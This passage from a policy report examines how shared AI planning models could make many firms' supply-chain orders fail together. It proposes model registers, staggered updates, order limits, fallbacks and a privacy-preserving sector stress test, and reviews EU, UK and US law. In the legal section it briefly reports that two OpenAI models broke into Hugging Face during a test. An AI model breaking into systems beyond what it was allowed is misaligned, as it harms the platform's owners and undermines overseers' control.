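Separate training data also help less if the models are built on the same foundation model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a foundation model handles port closures well, in which case each planning model built on it fails 2% of the time. There is a 10% chance that it handles them badly, in which case each fails 50% of the time. Two planning models built on separate foundation models would fail together about 0.5% of the time. If they shared one, they would fail together about 2.5% of the time, even if their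 developers had adapted it independently.

It is too early to require different models by law. Cohen and colleagues report no experiments, their results don't yet cover forecasts of quantities, and they leave training methods that directly penalise shared errors to future work. Rival developers would also need a way to compare their models' mistakes. A planning-software company could start sooner by training several versions of its model on different customers' records and dividing its customers between them. But a company could technically comply with a legal requirement by selling versions that differed in ordinary weeks and still failed together when a port closed.

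## Which oversight requirements would reduce the risk

A government could also let grocers use whichever models they like and try to limit the damage when many grocers' plans fail at once. Nobody appears to have tested such measures on AI planning, so the evidence comes from simulations, past shocks and other industries.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Who would run it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
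| Register of models | Any failure of a shared model, by showing who uses it | A regulator | Finance has a similar register |
| Stress test | Shared errors and convergent choice | A regulator or independent body | A Bank of England exercise |
| Staggered updates with notice | A fault in one model, or a sudden shift in orders | Software vendors and AI developers | The CrowdStrike failure |
| Limits on automatic order changes | Very large wrong orders | Firms, suppliers or ordering platforms | Simulations |
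| Tested manual fallback | Outages, and wrong answers once someone notices | Each firm | Maersk in 2017 |
| Minimum stocks | Sudden shortages, whatever the cause | Firms, under government rules | French firms in 2020 |
| Disclosure of spare capacity | Convergent choice | Suppliers and ordering platforms | The freight simulation |
| Shared incident reports | Faults that firms are slow to notice | A neutral body | Aviation |

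### A register of models

A register would record which software sets each large firm's orders, which model and version that software uses, and what share of the firm's orders it sets. EU financial firms already keep similar registers of their technology contracts, and supervisors began with these when looking for critical technology suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

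Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a firm can't tell from its own records how many others depend on the same model, so someone has to look at the whole sector. Shelby also notes that AI often comes inside a purchased product and is missing from the firm's own list of AI systems. Software vendors would therefore have to tell customers which models they use and update them after each change.

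A register of the AI models that firms use to plan their supply chains wouldn't prevent a failure, but it would show whether many firms use the same models. If a model did fail, the regulator would also know which firms to warn. Filling in the registration form should take little work, though keeping the entry current would take more.

### Smaller steps for updates and orders

A vendor could release an update to a tenth of its customers each week, measured by order volume, and keep the old version running until everyone has switched. In the earlier example, a faulty update made fifty grocers order 5,000 extra pallets. If only five grocers had received it in the first week, the excess would have been 500 pallets, which suppliers could easily provide. Staggering the release helps even when the new model is better. If each grocer skips one week's order because it now needs less stock, the canneries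 lose a tenth of their weekly orders for ten weeks instead of all their orders for one week.

The vendor would have to pay to run two versions at once, and urgent security fixes would need an exception. The rule should also cover prompts and data files, since CrowdStrike's fault was in a data file. Even then, a rollout that ended in February would not catch a fault that appears only at Easter.

Limits on automatic orders are harder to set. A firm might require a buyer to approve any order that differs from the usual quantity by more than 20%. That would stop wild mistakes, as the spending limit did in the Beer Game. But if all fifty grocers ordered 19% too much, suppliers would face 9,500 extra pallets, nearly four times their margin, and none of the orders would need approval. A 5% limit would keep the extra pallets within the margin. However, if a grocer's orders normally vary by about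 100 pallets around 1,000, buyers would have to approve 62% of them, and they would probably stop reading them closely.

A limit on total orders would work better. A cannery or ordering platform could automatically accept growth of up to 5% and ask buyers to confirm anything above that. A similar cap worked well in Kohli's market simulation. But confirmation would delay orders in a real heatwave. Canneries would also need an alarm for sudden drops in orders.

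### Working without the model

Staff can take over from a failed model only if the firm has enough of them, they still know how to do the job, and they practise. Many firms would say they have this fallback, but Shelby writes that one "that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A grocer could practise by ordering without AI for two days a year, but it should choose different days from its rivals. If fifty grocers all changed methods on the same morning, the drill might cause a jump in orders. The main cost is keeping skilled planners whom the firm doesn't need on most days.

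Staff also have to know when to take over. Shelby recommends regularly testing the model on cases with known answers, and deciding in advance how large an error counts as a failure. A grocer could ask its model every night to plan last year's Easter week, and switch to the fallback if the answer changed by more than, say, 10%.

Requiring firms to hold minimum stocks helps even when every model makes the same mistake. In the fertiliser example, farms ended up 49,000 tonnes short. If fertiliser costs £400 a tonne and storage and finance cost 10% of its value each year, holding that much extra would cost about £2 million a year, or £2 for each tonne that farms need. Switzerland already requires companies to store several months' supply of staples such as sugar, rice and cooking oil. But fresh food spoils, and large stocks of some chemicals are dangerous. The rules must also let firms use the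 stock in a shortage.

### Sharing information

Telling agents how much capacity each carrier had left was the only change that clearly reduced crowding in the freight simulation. Real suppliers may resist sharing this information, because a buyer who can see that a cannery is idle will ask for a discount. A platform could reveal less by showing only whether the cannery has room for a particular order.

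Sharing incident reports makes it partly an advantage for firms to use the same model, because every user has a chance to spot the same fault. Suppose each grocer has a 5% chance per week of noticing a subtle fault. A grocer on its own would take 20 weeks on average to notice it. If fifty grocers shared reports and noticed faults independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would report it in the first week. There would also be more false alarms, and firms may not want to admit mistakes. To reduce that reluctance in American aviation, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports from pilots and controllers.

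### A stress test for fifty grocers

A stress test would show how firms' orders add up before a real disruption does. The numbers below are invented.

1. An independent test body writes twenty scenarios. In each, a port closes for three weeks, and every grocer receives the same news, weather forecasts and delivery notices. The scripts also fix what customers will buy, so the test body knows that the grocers need 50,000 pallets a week in total. Suppliers can ship 52,500.
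2. Each grocer runs the scenarios on a copy of its planning system, with its usual model, prompts, order limits and buyers. The copy can't send real orders.
3. The grocers disguise their orders before sending them. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one grocer adds to its order and the other subtracts. If grocer A orders 1,120 pallets, grocer B orders 1,090 and their secret number is 350, A reports 1,470 and B reports 740. The total is still 2,210, but neither report reveals an order.
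4. The test body adds up the reports for each scenario. In one, the total is 56,000 pallets, which is 3,500 more than suppliers can ship.
5. The test body then tells each grocer what its customers would have bought. The grocers work out the squares of their errors and report them in the same disguised way. The results show that a grocer's typical error is 120 pallets and the typical error in the total is 3,850.
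6. If the grocers' errors were independent, the typical error in the total would be 120 × √50, or 849 pallets. The actual variance is 20.6 times as large. Under the earlier formula, this ratio equals 1 + 49ρ, so ρ is 0.4.

The sector passes if total orders exceed 52,500 pallets in no more than two of the twenty scenarios. With these errors, total orders would exceed that limit in about 26% of scenarios, so the sector would have an 8% chance of passing. If ρ were 0.05, that chance would be about 90%. A full test would set similar limits for under-ordering and for orders placed with each large supplier.

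The pass mark uses total orders rather than ρ because twenty scenarios give only a rough estimate of ρ. In this example, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. A limit on ρ would also reward firms for adding noise.

If the sector fails the test, the test body can use the register to total the orders placed by each model's users. If one model's users over-order much more than the rest, that model's vendor should investigate. If all the groups over-order alike, changing vendors won't help much, and the sector may need more stock or a limit on total orders. Repeating the test with the grocers' older planning programs would show how much correlation AI adds. Running it with the model switched off would test the grocers' fallbacks.

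Running 50,000 ordering decisions in each of twenty scenarios would cost a grocer about $6,000 at the price quoted earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Staff time would probably cost more. A grocer could cheat by using a more cautious system for the test, so inspectors should also have the test copy replay a past week and compare its orders with those the grocer actually sent.

The Bank of England ran a comparable exercise in 2023 and 2024, when it asked about fifty banks, insurers, funds and other financial firms how they would respond to the same hypothetical market shock. Their combined responses made the shock worse, and some firms were counting on loans that their banks didn't plan to make. The exercise relied on what firms said they would do, but a supply chain test could use the actual orders that planning systems produce.

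Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals that tell each other how much they plan to buy can break the law even if they never discuss prices. The test reduces this danger because the scenarios are fictional, the grocers send their figures only to the test body, and the disguise hides each order even from that body. The test body should publish only sector-wide results, after a delay, and avoid totals for groups so small that a firm could work out a rival's order. A legal duty to take part would also be safer for firms than a test they organised themselves. Governments can also make exceptions, as Britain did in 2020 when it relaxed competition law so that supermarkets could share information about stocks.

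### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits planning errors poorly. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the risk must be significant, able to spread along the value chain, and specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An error that affects fifty grocers could meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because older models can also make planning errors, such as failing to account for a public holiday. The official Code of Practice for developers names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation,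 and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks, but they could easily follow the Code without checking whether their customers over-order at the same time. Because each developer assesses its own models, nobody has to look for errors that rival models share.

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Firms that build products on a model can complain if its developer breaks the rules, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform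 Hugging Face during a test. The same article quotes a member of the European Parliament complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment signed on July 8, left the systemic-risk duties in place but delayed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The high-risk rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They probably won't cover planning software anyway. For infrastructure, the high-risk list covers safety components in digital networks, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The amendment excludes from "safety components" any AI used only for efficiency, automation or performance optimisation unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health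 or safety. That exclusion might not apply to a model that could overfill a chemical store, but chemical plants aren't on the infrastructure list.

Financial rules come closest to what supply chains would need. In November 2025, EU supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers, including cloud, data-centre and network companies (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025). They considered how hard each supplier would be to replace and how many firms depended on it. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, the 19 include SAP and Oracle, which also sell supply-chain planning software.

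Britain began similar oversight in July 2026 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models, but none of the nine is mainly an AI developer. HM Treasury expects to name only a small share of all suppliers, according to its *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024).

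British oversight covers only services to finance, so regulators can ask whether a failure at Microsoft would stop fifty banks, but not whether it would leave many grocers unable to order stock.

**EU resilience and cybersecurity rules** cover some supply chain firms. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires medium-sized and large firms in listed sectors to manage cyber risks, plan for continuity and give early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. The list includes food wholesalers and manufacturers, chemical companies, airlines, railways and shipping lines. The Critical Entities Resilience directive, also from 2022, covers physical disruptions as well. It requires firms that governments name as critical to identify alternative supply chains. These include some firms in food and transport but none in chemicals.

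AI planning has gone furthest in food retail and freight. But neither directive generally covers road hauliers, and supermarkets are covered only if they also act as wholesalers or manufacturers.

The United States has no close equivalent. Bank regulators can examine the services that technology suppliers provide to banks. A 2022 law calls for mandatory reports of major cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, which includes food, chemicals and transport. California requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, but its law focuses on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. As of October 2026, the federal government had not published its framework for advanced models.

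### What these laws leave out

None of these laws requires a grocer to disclose which model sets its orders, or a vendor to stagger an update and warn customers in advance. They also do not require anyone to test the combined effect of rival firms' orders.

Firms may also not have to report a wrong forecast. NIS2 covers compromised data and systems, so a model that runs normally but orders too much probably doesn't count as an incident. Under the broader resilience directive, a food wholesaler named as critical would have to report an incident that seriously disrupted its service, or could have done so, even if its own planning model was the cause. But this duty covers only firms that governments have named, so many other users of the same model might not have to report anything.

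A crisis law that took effect in May 2026 gives the EU one power that would help with spare capacity. The Commission can ask companies about their stocks and production capacity, but only after EU governments declare an emergency. By then, grocers using the same AI model may already have sent their orders to the same cannery.

### The case against new rules

The strongest objection is that nobody has documented a shortage caused by a shared AI planning model. Kolt and colleagues reply in general terms that when failures spread quickly through connected systems, the harm from waiting grows multiplicatively, while the burden of acting early grows only additively. They acknowledge the usual criticism of such precaution, that it gives up too many of a technology's benefits.

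Waiting for a first failure is safer in some supply chains than in others. A mistaken tomato order doesn't spread like a disease, and weeks of stock give planners time to correct it. Waiting is riskier with carbon dioxide, because users store only a few days' supply. The lack of evidence is also partly due to a lack of reporting. A register and a pilot stress test would help provide that evidence, and they would cost much less than requiring firms to hold more stock.

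New rules could also make the market more concentrated. If compliance costs a vendor £1 million a year, that is £1,000 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers, but £50,000 for one with 20. Grocers might then move to the larger vendor, so even more of them would share a model. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and that this year's amendment mostly gave Brussels more time. According to the amendment itself, compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, partly because technical standards were late.

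A narrower rule would avoid some of this cost by requiring only firms that supply a large share of an essential product to register, and by letting a vendor make one disclosure for all its customers. Small vendors would still pay more per customer than large ones for staggered updates, because they would spread the cost of running two versions over fewer customers.

Uniform rules might also make firms more alike. Grocers preparing for the same stress test may all choose the same model because it scores well, and if they all have the same order limit, their buyers will get alerts on the same morning. In the early 2000s, economists raised a similar worry about new rules that encouraged banks to measure risk in similar ways.

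The test body could reduce this problem by keeping scenarios secret until test day and changing them each year. Regulators could also judge the total and let firms choose their own remedies. Order limits needn't be identical, since varied settings were the most effective single measure in Kohli's simulation.

Regulators may not have enough staff for any of this oversight. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when enforcement began. None of the unit's main tasks involves supply chains. A food or transport ministry would know more about orders and capacity, though probably less about AI. It could start by running one test before the spring season on a product such as fertiliser, where a dozen distributors might provide most of a region's supply.
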